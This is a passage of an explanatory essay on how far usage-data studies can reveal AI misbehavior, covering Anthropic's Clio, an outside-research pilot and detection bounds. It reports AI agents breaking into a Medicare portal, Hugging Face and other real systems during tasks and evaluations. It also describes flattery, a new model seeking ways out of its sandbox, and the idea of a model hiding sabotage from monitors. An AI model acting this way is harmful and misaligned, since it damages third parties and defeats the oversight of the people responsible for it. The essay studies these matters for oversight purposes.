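The questions about actual harm had the weakest support. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the wording until the model agreed with them on a handful of confirmed cases, and they found no confirmed cases for value judgments. They describe their rates as a likely lower bound, since a person who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to mention it. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but some of the cases they counted could still be false. They say their results give a broad picture, not precise estimates.

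### Whether it has become more common

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers couldn't compare December 2025 with the year before. Instead, they used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 and asked the same questions about each month's conversations.

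Moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm also increased in the summer, then fell toward the end of the period. The sharp rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so the new models are an obvious possible cause.

There are several other possible explanations for the increase. Users talked more about relationships and similar subjects, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so the change of topic can't explain the whole increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The people who give feedback may also have changed. If newer models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will press thumbs-down over broken code, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of those that receive feedback. Sharma and colleagues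 also point out that the increase continued over several months, whereas a new model alone would more likely cause a sudden jump. They don't attribute the trend to any single cause.

Researchers could separate changes in the model from changes in its users by giving old and new models the same conversations, as in Anthropic's test of flattery. OpenAI also builds tests from de-identified production traffic. Such tests can show what a new model would say next, but not how the person would have responded.

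Users gave a higher share of thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They did the same for conversations in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief, which makes sense if they didn't know it was false. Ratings were much lower when users showed signs of regretting an action. A developer that relied on complaints would therefore miss many of the cases in which Claude misled people without their realizing it.

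Sharma and colleagues also checked whether training might reward this behavior. They used a *preference model*, which scores a model's answers during training, to choose the highest-scoring of 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. This did not make disempowering responses much more or less common.

### How agents behave

Agents can cause harm that conversations about relationships would not reveal. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and with agents that use Claude through the API. It mainly examined how much autonomy people allow agents, how this changes with experience, what fields agents work in, and whether their actions are risky.

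Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, a post on a software company's blog, gives these results for the API:

- 80% of actions came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These figures on exposure to risk are reassuring, though even 0.8% amounts to 8,000 irreversible actions in every million. But they don't measure misbehavior. An email to a customer is irreversible and may be what the business wanted. Opening a private folder can have harmless effects and still go beyond what the user allowed. Counting such cases would require comparing each action with the agent's instructions.

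Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, as tasks become more complex, Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. This suggests that Claude is somewhat cautious, but it doesn't show how often Claude carried on when it should have asked.

### Which behaviors the researchers looked for

Only a few of these findings were unplanned. Researchers were not looking for "dominance" when it appeared among Claude's values, or for users who ordered Claude to call them "Master". Both findings, though, came from facets that already concerned the assistant's conduct or the user's relationship with it, not from clusters of ordinary requests.

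Sharma and colleagues show how open-ended analysis can improve the targeted questions that follow it. Before writing their scales, they had a model summarize anything in the feedback conversations that concerned power, dependence or the relationship between user and AI. They clustered the summaries and used the results, along with their own reasoning, to decide what to measure, including distorted beliefs.

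The studies report rates of pushback, flattery and distorted beliefs because researchers wrote questions about each. They report no comparable rates for agents exceeding their instructions or for deliberate deception, in which a model tells a user something despite having evidence that it is false. Anthropic says it has begun to monitor whether Claude's guidance is honest in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, but the guidance study measured only flattery.

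All of the conversation studies would probably miss the hypothetical programmer whose assistant falsely reported that 14 tests had passed. Huang and colleagues filter out mostly factual tasks, including fixing a function. Sharma and colleagues screen out purely technical conversations, and their scale for beliefs excludes failed tasks. The other two studies cover emotional conversations and personal decisions. Yet software development was by far the most common use of Claude in the December 2025 sample.

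## Checks by people outside the company

Anthropic's staff wrote the questions used to measure its published rates of flattery, pushback and distorted beliefs. Claude models answered those questions about the conversations, and the company decided what to publish. Readers can't read the conversations themselves, so they would probably not notice a badly worded question, a model that is too lenient toward Claude, or an embarrassing result that Anthropic left out. Outsiders can catch some of these problems, depending on what they are allowed to ask, read and publish.

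### The 2026 pilot

In its 2026 pilot program, Anthropic let three outside groups write the questions. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. Each group had its own sample of about 250,000 conversations from consumer accounts:

| Group | Product | Question | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and Language Technologies Lab, Stanford | Claude.ai | How do people and Claude share work, and where does it go wrong? | People usually direct the work and adapt what Claude produces |
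| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | Claude.ai | How do people feel while using Claude, and how does this relate to its behavior? | A warmer Claude goes with more positive users, and refusals or disagreement go with pushback |
| METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models | Claude Code | How much time do coding agents save? | Newer models appear to save significantly more than older ones |

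As of early December 2026, only the Stanford group had published its full paper, and Anthropic's announcement still described the other two as unfinished.

Anthropic's researchers helped each group put its questions into a form the tool could use. After trial runs on WildChat, the groups could revise one last time, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version. Anthropic then ran the analysis, and its staff read every cluster description before handing over the results. The groups had about 60 days to analyze the results and share a first draft.

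### What the Stanford group found

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rated the stakes of each task based on how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage it would do. It rated 44% of tasks as "consequential", such as a delicate email to a client, and 12% as "high stakes", such as a regulatory filing.

Anthropic's announcement overstates a result when it says that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. The figure is 56% of the conversations that contained a task to rate, or about 37% of all conversations, because 34% contained no such task. The paper's abstract similarly says Claude actively taught the user in 67% of conversations, but this leaves out the 30% in which the user wasn't trying to learn anything. The share of all conversations is 47%. Readers can make both corrections because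 the paper gives the underlying counts.

People led the work, with Claude assisting, in 72% of conversations. Claude worked with little or no human input in 18% of conversations overall, but in 59% of those about making slide presentations. On high-stakes tasks, people were less likely to rework or criticize Claude's output than on consequential ones, and more likely just to ask for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry this could weaken human oversight where it matters most.

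The part of the study closest to misbehavior is about *friction*, meaning anything that slows the user's progress toward a goal. Friction appeared in 49.7% of conversations. In 8.3% of those, the source was *hallucination*, meaning a model presenting something false as fact. That is about 10,300 conversations, or 4% of the whole sample.

This 4% is a poor estimate of how often Claude makes things up. In the earlier example, the assistant falsely reported that 14 tests had passed, and the programmer thanked it and left. Nothing slowed the programmer down, so a question about friction would probably miss the conversation.

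Flattery could even count as a success. When users challenged Claude's reasoning, 81.5% of the conversations had "productive" outcomes, meaning the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning. If a user's challenge was mistaken and Claude gave in, the conversation might still look like a useful clarification. Distinguishing such cases from real clarifications would require checking who was right.

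### Errors the groups couldn't check

For each of their questions, Shao and colleagues labeled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those from Claude Haiku 4.5. At first, the model was right only 56% of the time. They used the disagreements to rewrite the questions until the model got everything right.

The low starting score shows how much a researcher can learn from reading the conversations. The perfect final score is much less informative, because the researchers had adjusted the questions to fit those same ten conversations. Even without that adjustment, a model that is right 75% of the time would get all ten right about once in 18 attempts.

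They then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers were spread across the available categories. Their measure was *normalized entropy*:

*−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K) ÷ log K*

K is the number of possible answers, and each p is the share of conversations that received a given answer. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. The question about whether friction was productive scored 0.75.

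This test can identify a question that is uninformative because its answer never changes. It can't show that the answers are correct, since a model that answered at random would score close to 1. It would also be a bad way to choose questions about rare misbehavior. If an assistant flatters the user in 0.5% of conversations, a yes-or-no question about flattery would score about 0.05 even if every answer were correct.

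Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check the labels against the Claude conversations. They expect few mistakes, but the pilot didn't measure how many there were.

The Oxford results could also overstate the link between how the assistant behaved and how the user felt, because Claude judged both. If a cheerful exchange makes Claude more likely to label the assistant "warm" and the user "positive", those labels will appear together more often than they should. Researchers could test this by having Claude judge the user's feelings from the user's messages alone, and the assistant's warmth from the assistant's messages alone.

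METR's study depends on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI. METR compared such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that they were correlated. But if Claude's estimates were exactly double the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect and the estimated speedup would be twice the real one. A comparison between old and new models is more reliable, because a constant error would affect both equally. It could still mislead if people gave the new model different kinds of tasks.

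Before the pilot, METR had analyzed Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR warns that the model's time estimates had been compared with only 34 known answers. The sample was very small and unrepresentative, but METR had the transcripts, whereas in the pilot it had results from 250,000 conversations that it couldn't read.

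Researchers also couldn't look inside a cluster to check whether its title was fair. Anthropic warns that a title may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", or a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence".

### What Anthropic could hold back

Anthropic's contracts with the groups let it review their work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, the company's confidential information, and research accuracy. Otherwise, the groups could publish whatever they found, even if it was inconvenient for Anthropic. The company requested some corrections to the drafts and says these concerned descriptions of how the tool works.

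Anthropic also removed or edited some clusters before the groups saw them:

| Group | Share of open-ended clusters | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford, not counting one question withheld entirely | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says these clusters described how users got around its safeguards. It kept most clusters that described only what rule-breakers wanted, and it gave the groups a brief reason for each change. Shao and colleagues describe the removed material more broadly, as conversations that didn't comply with the usage policies.

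Keeping jailbreak methods out of a public dataset is sensible, but the clusters that describe them could also contain some of the best evidence of how Claude behaves when its safeguards fail. Anthropic could show those clusters to a few trusted safety researchers without publishing them.

Everything else the groups received is public. *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a blog post by the privacy software company Captain Compliance, reports that the release contains 2,077 rows of data. The release includes 153 country clusters from the Stanford study, although the 2024 version of Clio didn't support analysis by geography. Other researchers can use the data to check the groups' calculations and look for results the groups missed.

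Readers can also work out some small counts that Anthropic suppressed. If a question has three answers and the dataset gives the totals for two, a reader may be able to find the third by subtraction. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it exposes a person, a small group or an organization. It could be useful for safety research, because readers might be able to recover a count of ten deceptive conversations even though a cluster of ten would be too small to publish.

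The contracts made it harder for Anthropic to suppress unwelcome results, but the company still chose which groups could ask questions. It picked ones it already knew and trusted, and it paid for the analysis. Anthropic says it didn't steer the questions based on whether the results would make it look good. Even so, none of the three projects was designed to measure deception or agents that exceed their instructions.

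METR's proposal resembled Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. If two teams reach the same conclusion from different samples, the conclusion is less likely to be an accident of one team's choices. It could still be wrong if both teams used Claude to judge the sessions and Claude made the same mistakes each time.

Anthropic found that the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, and it hasn't decided how far to expand the program. It is inviting other researchers to say what they would study.

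### Public and donated conversations

Researchers don't need Anthropic's permission to test the method on public data. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Clio because Clio was the only system of its kind documented well enough to rebuild. Since they had created the patients' conversations, they knew what each summary should have left out.

The same approach could test whether Clio detects misbehavior. Researchers could add 100 conversations with invented test results to WildChat, run a directed question about false claims, and count how many of them Clio finds. They could also swap in another developer's model and compare the answers. Anthropic would not control which results they published.

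However, good results on WildChat may not carry over to private conversations. Anthropic used WildChat to test its definitions for the 2025 study of emotional conversations, and the first validation sample contained so many requests to create content that staff decided to exclude such tasks. WildChat also consists of single sessions from anonymous users, so researchers can't use it to study an assistant that mistreats the same person repeatedly.

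Users can also give researchers their conversations directly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's 2025 paper, is based on conversations from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers recruited them through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks.

They tested their classifiers with *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

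*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Simple agreement, such as Anthropic's 89.8% for pushback, can be high even for a program that always answers "no", but that program's kappa would be 0.

On 194 examples, the kappa was 0.82 for classifying conversations as work, coursework or personal. It was only 0.55 for a second classifier, and 0.44 in Nigeria. Deciding whether an assistant was deceptive or flattering would probably be harder than either task.

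The researchers plan to let academics apply for access to some of the conversations, under an agreement that forbids identifying anyone. Other teams could then read the text and challenge the labels, and OpenAI couldn't stop them from publishing.

Donated conversations have their own bias, because people may withhold the most private or embarrassing ones. Someone who believes that a chatbot has confirmed a conspiracy against them may not want to share the evidence. There will probably also be too few donations to study rare behavior. At the 0.076% rate that Sharma and colleagues found for severe potential to distort beliefs, 10,000 conversations would contain about eight cases.

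### Letting outsiders read private conversations

A developer could instead let outside auditors read a sample of private conversations in a secure room, where they couldn't copy anything. The table compares this possibility with the other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Badly worded question | Biased model judge | Selective publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer studies its own data | Outsiders can criticize the wording if it is public | Outsiders can't check | Outsiders can't check |
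| Outsiders write questions, as in the pilot | They can catch errors that appear on WildChat | They can't check on private data | Contracts limit it, but the developer chooses the projects |
| Outsiders run the method on public data | They can catch it by reading the text | They can catch it, except for leniency toward models missing from the data | The developer has no veto |
| Users donate conversations | Researchers can catch it by reading the text | Researchers can catch it by reading the text | The developer has no veto, but users choose what to share |
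| Auditors read a private sample | They can catch it | They can catch it | They can catch it only if they choose the sample and can publish |

Auditors who read conversations would find false alarms much more easily than missed cases. A sample of 200 flagged conversations would give them a good idea of how many flags were false. But in the earlier example of deception in one of every 10,000 conversations, the model missed ten cases in a million, so auditors would have to read about 100,000 unflagged conversations on average to find one.

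Outsiders could measure misses with less work by writing their own test cases. Auditors could write 200 conversations in which an assistant deceives the user and have the developer ask its model the usual question about each one. If the model flagged 180, its sensitivity on those cases would be 90%, plus or minus about four percentage points. Nobody would need to read a private conversation. The main difficulty would be making the deception as subtle as it is in real use, since a model that catches obvious lies may miss plausible ones.

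Somebody has to read real conversations to check for false alarms, and many users would object to outsiders doing so. Auditors could start with users who have agreed to share their data, although those users may not be typical. The Claude Code users in METR's sample had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, but that is different from agreeing to let an outside auditor read it, so Anthropic would need to ask them again.

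A company that expects bad results can also refuse to admit auditors. A legal duty to provide access would remove that choice. To prevent selective publication, the law would also have to let auditors choose their own questions and samples, and publish the error rates they find. If the law required only usage statistics, developers could comply by releasing tables of popular topics that contain nothing about how their models behave.

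## Whether finding little misbehavior shows there is little

Suppose a developer reports that it found no deception in a million conversations. Many readers will conclude that its model rarely deceives anyone. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The sample represents the traffic people are worried about.
2. When the model misbehaves, it leaves some trace in the transcript.
3. The model that reads the transcript reports the trace.
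4. The report survives the grouping, thresholds and reviews that follow.
5. The developer publishes the result.

If all five hold, low reported rates mean low real rates.

Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio "cannot conclusively prove the absence of certain patterns or behaviors", because mistakes in the pipeline or deliberate evasion could hide harmful ones. But a result that falls short of proof can still be good evidence, so it still matters how strong each premise is.

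### Objections to the premises

The sample often leaves out the traffic that matters most. In October 2026, Anthropic's head of safeguards, David Orr, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that a "lengthy, deep investigation" had found no breaches of Australian government systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. He added that Anthropic sees much less of what its business customers do, because they tend to have stricter rules on deleting data, according to Portfolio's *Önállóan indultak támadásra az amerikai mesterséges intelligencia ügynökök, kiakadt Ausztrália* (2026). Businesses and consumers use much the same models, so how much a model flatters one group is some guide to how much it flatters the other. This inference is much less reasonable for break-ins, because an assistant that can only chat has no way to commit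 one.

Even a complete transcript may contain no sign of misbehavior. If a model deliberately gives slightly worse advice than it could, the advice looks like an honest mistake or, to a reader who doesn't know the subject, like good advice. Harmful actions by agents, such as deleting files, are easier to detect, because an agent has to issue commands to do anything, and a full log will contain them.

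The model that reads the conversations can miss signs of misbehavior, or the text can mislead it. CLIOPATRA showed that planted text can steer Clio's summaries, and a misbehaving model could write such text into its own replies, although this is speculation. Developers can answer much of the objection by testing the reading model on known misbehavior and correcting the published rate for the cases it misses.

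Clio's clusters can hide rare cases even when the model reading the conversations has reported them correctly. Counting that model's answers to a directed question avoids this, but the count will still miss some cases if a second model or a staff member dismisses true flags as false alarms.

Developers can also keep bad results to themselves, although Anthropic has published unflattering figures such as the 25% rate of flattery about relationships. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, and that OpenAI acknowledged its agents were involved. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after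 report exposed another incident* reports that the company did not disclose the event earlier because, it said, the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". The story came out anyway, but the researchers could reconstruct the episode from a public edit history, and outsiders have no comparable record of private conversations.

### How the losses combine

Suppose a kind of misbehavior leaves a visible trace in 80% of cases. The reading model reports 70% of those traces, and 90% of the reports survive the later steps. The share of all cases that the developer sees is:

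*0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504*

Together, the steps miss about half the cases, although no single step performs terribly. When the count is zero, the usual upper bound on the rate is 3 ÷ n. Dividing that by 0.504, the share of cases detected, raises it to about 6 ÷ n. For a million conversations, the bound rises from one in 333,000 to one in 168,000.

A factor of two is tolerable, but these percentages are invented, and developers have rarely published real ones for misbehavior. A single weak step can also largely determine the bound. If the reading model reported 7% of the traces instead of 70%, the bound would be 60 ÷ n.

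The multiplication is valid only if each percentage describes the cases that got through the previous step. A developer might find that its reading model catches 70% of the lies in a set of test conversations, but if those lies are more blatant than the real ones, the 70% doesn't apply to the real ones. The three steps are also likely to fail together, because a subtle lie leaves little evidence, the reading model is less sure about it, and a reviewer is more likely to dismiss the flag.

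Publication affects which results readers see, but it isn't a factor in the product, because once a developer has published a result, the bound applies to it. A developer could ask ten questions about its model's conduct and accurately report only the eight reassuring answers. Readers would have eight valid bounds and no information about the other two behaviors.

Traffic outside the sample gets no bound at all. If a service never stores a fifth of its conversations, finding zero cases in the rest is mathematically compatible with misbehavior in every unstored one. Nobody would believe that, but what rules it out is an assumption about the missing traffic and not the data. Suppose the unstored conversations contain misbehavior at most ten times as often as the stored ones. The bound for the whole service is then:

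*(0.8 + 0.2 × 10) × 6 ÷ n ≈ 17 ÷ n*

If the unstored conversations could be a hundred times as bad as the stored ones, the bound is about 125 ÷ n. Consumer conversations don't show which multiplier is right, and a large one isn't absurd if the unstored fifth comes from agents with access to a company's systems.

### If the model hides what it does

The calculation so far assumes that cases are missed at random, whether the misbehavior is serious or trivial. That would be false for a model that chose when to hide its conduct. Such a model might flatter people openly, as current models do, but sabotage code only in ways that the reading model would never notice. The developer could then estimate the rate of flattery reasonably well, but not the rate of sabotage.

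The table shows what happens to the bound when some share of the misbehavior is completely hidden and the developer sees half of the rest:

| Share of misbehavior that is hidden | Share of all cases seen | Upper bound after zero cases in a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | One in 168,000 |
| 50% | 25% | One in 84,000 |
| 90% | 5% | One in 16,800 |
| 99% | 0.5% | One in 1,680 |
| All | 0% | No bound |

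An analyst can't tell from the transcripts which row applies, because the hidden cases look like good behavior. Planted test cases don't settle the question either, because their writers may leave clues that the model would avoid.

Selective hiding would also make comparisons between models misleading. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 100 of a million conversations, and the developer finds 50 of them. Its successor misbehaves in 200 of a million but hides most of them well, so the developer finds only 20. The reported rate falls by 60% while the real rate doubles. Training a model against the same grader that produces the count could be enough to cause this, even if nobody intends it.

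In most of the incidents that came to light in 2026, the models made little effort to hide their conduct from anyone reading the logs. This is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence that hidden misbehavior is rare, because people would have found mainly unhidden cases even if hidden ones were common.

### What a low rate can establish

Low measured rates are the strongest evidence against misbehavior that is common and visible. If a model deceived users in one of every 1,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 250 cases. Even a process that detected only 5% of them should find about 12, and its chance of finding none would be less than one in 200,000. Researchers can therefore rule out visible deception on that scale without knowing the precise detection rate, as long as they know the process works at all.

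Users provide a second check on the most conspicuous failures, which they can notice without cluster analysis. In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Such reports don't provide a rate, but users would soon contradict an AI company that claimed its agents never deleted data without permission.

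Real conversations also have advantages over safety tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, which makes the result too reassuring. Real conversations largely avoid this problem because they are what the tests try to imitate. They also far outnumber the conversations in any set of tests.

In March 2026, OpenAI published a result of this kind for agents, from a system that had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. IT Brief UK reports that no real session triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for conduct such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking the model. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million and the monitor detects half of all cases, the true rate of top-severity conduct was probably below one in 3.3 million sessions.

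That is strong evidence about open scheming by those models in that setting. The evidence that the monitor is sensitive is weaker. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but employees report what they happen to notice, so this mostly tests the monitor on conspicuous cases.

A low rate of misbehavior in one model may not carry over to the next, either. OpenAI describes a new model, built to work on tasks for a long time, that often kept looking for ways to act outside its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to contain it, where earlier models would stop and return to the user. The company says it can use what it learns from limited use to improve its tests and safeguards before giving more people access. Low rates are probably more useful as one input to this kind of gradual release than as a conclusion about models in general.

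### The Medicare break-in

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government agency, it turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

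By August 12, 54 days after the break-in, OpenAI's security team had documented it. The company was then reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun looking for such incidents after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on September 10. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email.

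Aggregate analysis of customers' conversations could not have found this break-in, because no customer was involved. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. A study that sampled ChatGPT users in June could have correctly found no hacking among them, but it would have been wrong to conclude that none of OpenAI's models were hacking that month.

Even if the run had been in Clio's sample, Clio would probably have put it in a cluster about medical spending, because the evidence of unauthorized access was in the agent's commands and not in the request. Finding it would have required a search specifically for unauthorized access, which is essentially what OpenAI did when it reviewed its records.

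The review is therefore evidence for using models to read transcripts at scale. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on having its models help search about 50 petabytes of data, and it had notified more than 100 organizations of incidents. A modest sample would probably have included none of the runs that caused them. If there were 100 such runs among two billion, a random sample of a million would have had about a 5% chance of including even one. The 100 and the two billion are only order-of-magnitude guesses, since one run can affect several organizations and several runs can affect one.

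### Break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic found its own cases the same way. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs. By the next day it had identified six runs in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organizations Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

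All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude's prompt described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environment, had left it connected to the internet.

Clio's published studies did not cover these runs, just as OpenAI's user data did not cover the Medicare agent. The evaluations ran on separate infrastructure, without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to released models. Analyzing all 141,006 runs with Clio would probably not have helped, because six cases can't fill a cluster of 50, and many of the other runs also involved attacking something. A random sample of 10,000 runs would have missed all six cases about 64% of the time.

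A directed question might have failed too. The reading model would have to realize that the system Claude attacked was real, despite a prompt that called everything a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 got this wrong during the attack itself, when it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it reasoned that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the environment was staged, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Another Claude model reading the transcript might accept the same argument.

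Here, the models became more dangerous because they believed they were being tested, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognize a test. Only an internal research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 came to recognize that its target was real but continued. Six uncontrolled runs are too few to rank the models, as Anthropic acknowledges, but the same confusion could occur in ordinary use if an agent mistakes a customer's live system for an exercise.

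### Warnings that staff saw

The five premises leave out the step between reporting a trace and publishing a result, in which somebody has to understand what the trace means. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Another team had seen an agent using the message board about a month earlier. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July.

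OpenAI learned of other cases from outsiders. It says Irregular notified it on July 29 that a testing environment had again been connected to the internet by mistake. An OpenAI spokesperson said the conditions in that case "do not reflect ordinary use". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties in separate British safety tests.

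One can fairly object to treating these incidents as evidence about released models, because the evaluations had reduced safeguards and Anthropic says the protections on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. OpenAI likewise traces the Hugging Face attack to a research model that it never intended to release. The incidents don't show that customers' agents are breaking into government websites undetected, but they do mean that a low rate of misbehavior in customers' conversations is no guide to what unreleased models do inside a company.

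Developers have less excuse for that gap than for the gaps in their customer data. They generally don't need a minimum cluster size to protect users when they analyze evaluation and training runs, and they can keep the complete logs and let their staff read them. Before July, Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts thoroughly enough to notice its six cases, but it identified all of them within a day of starting to look.
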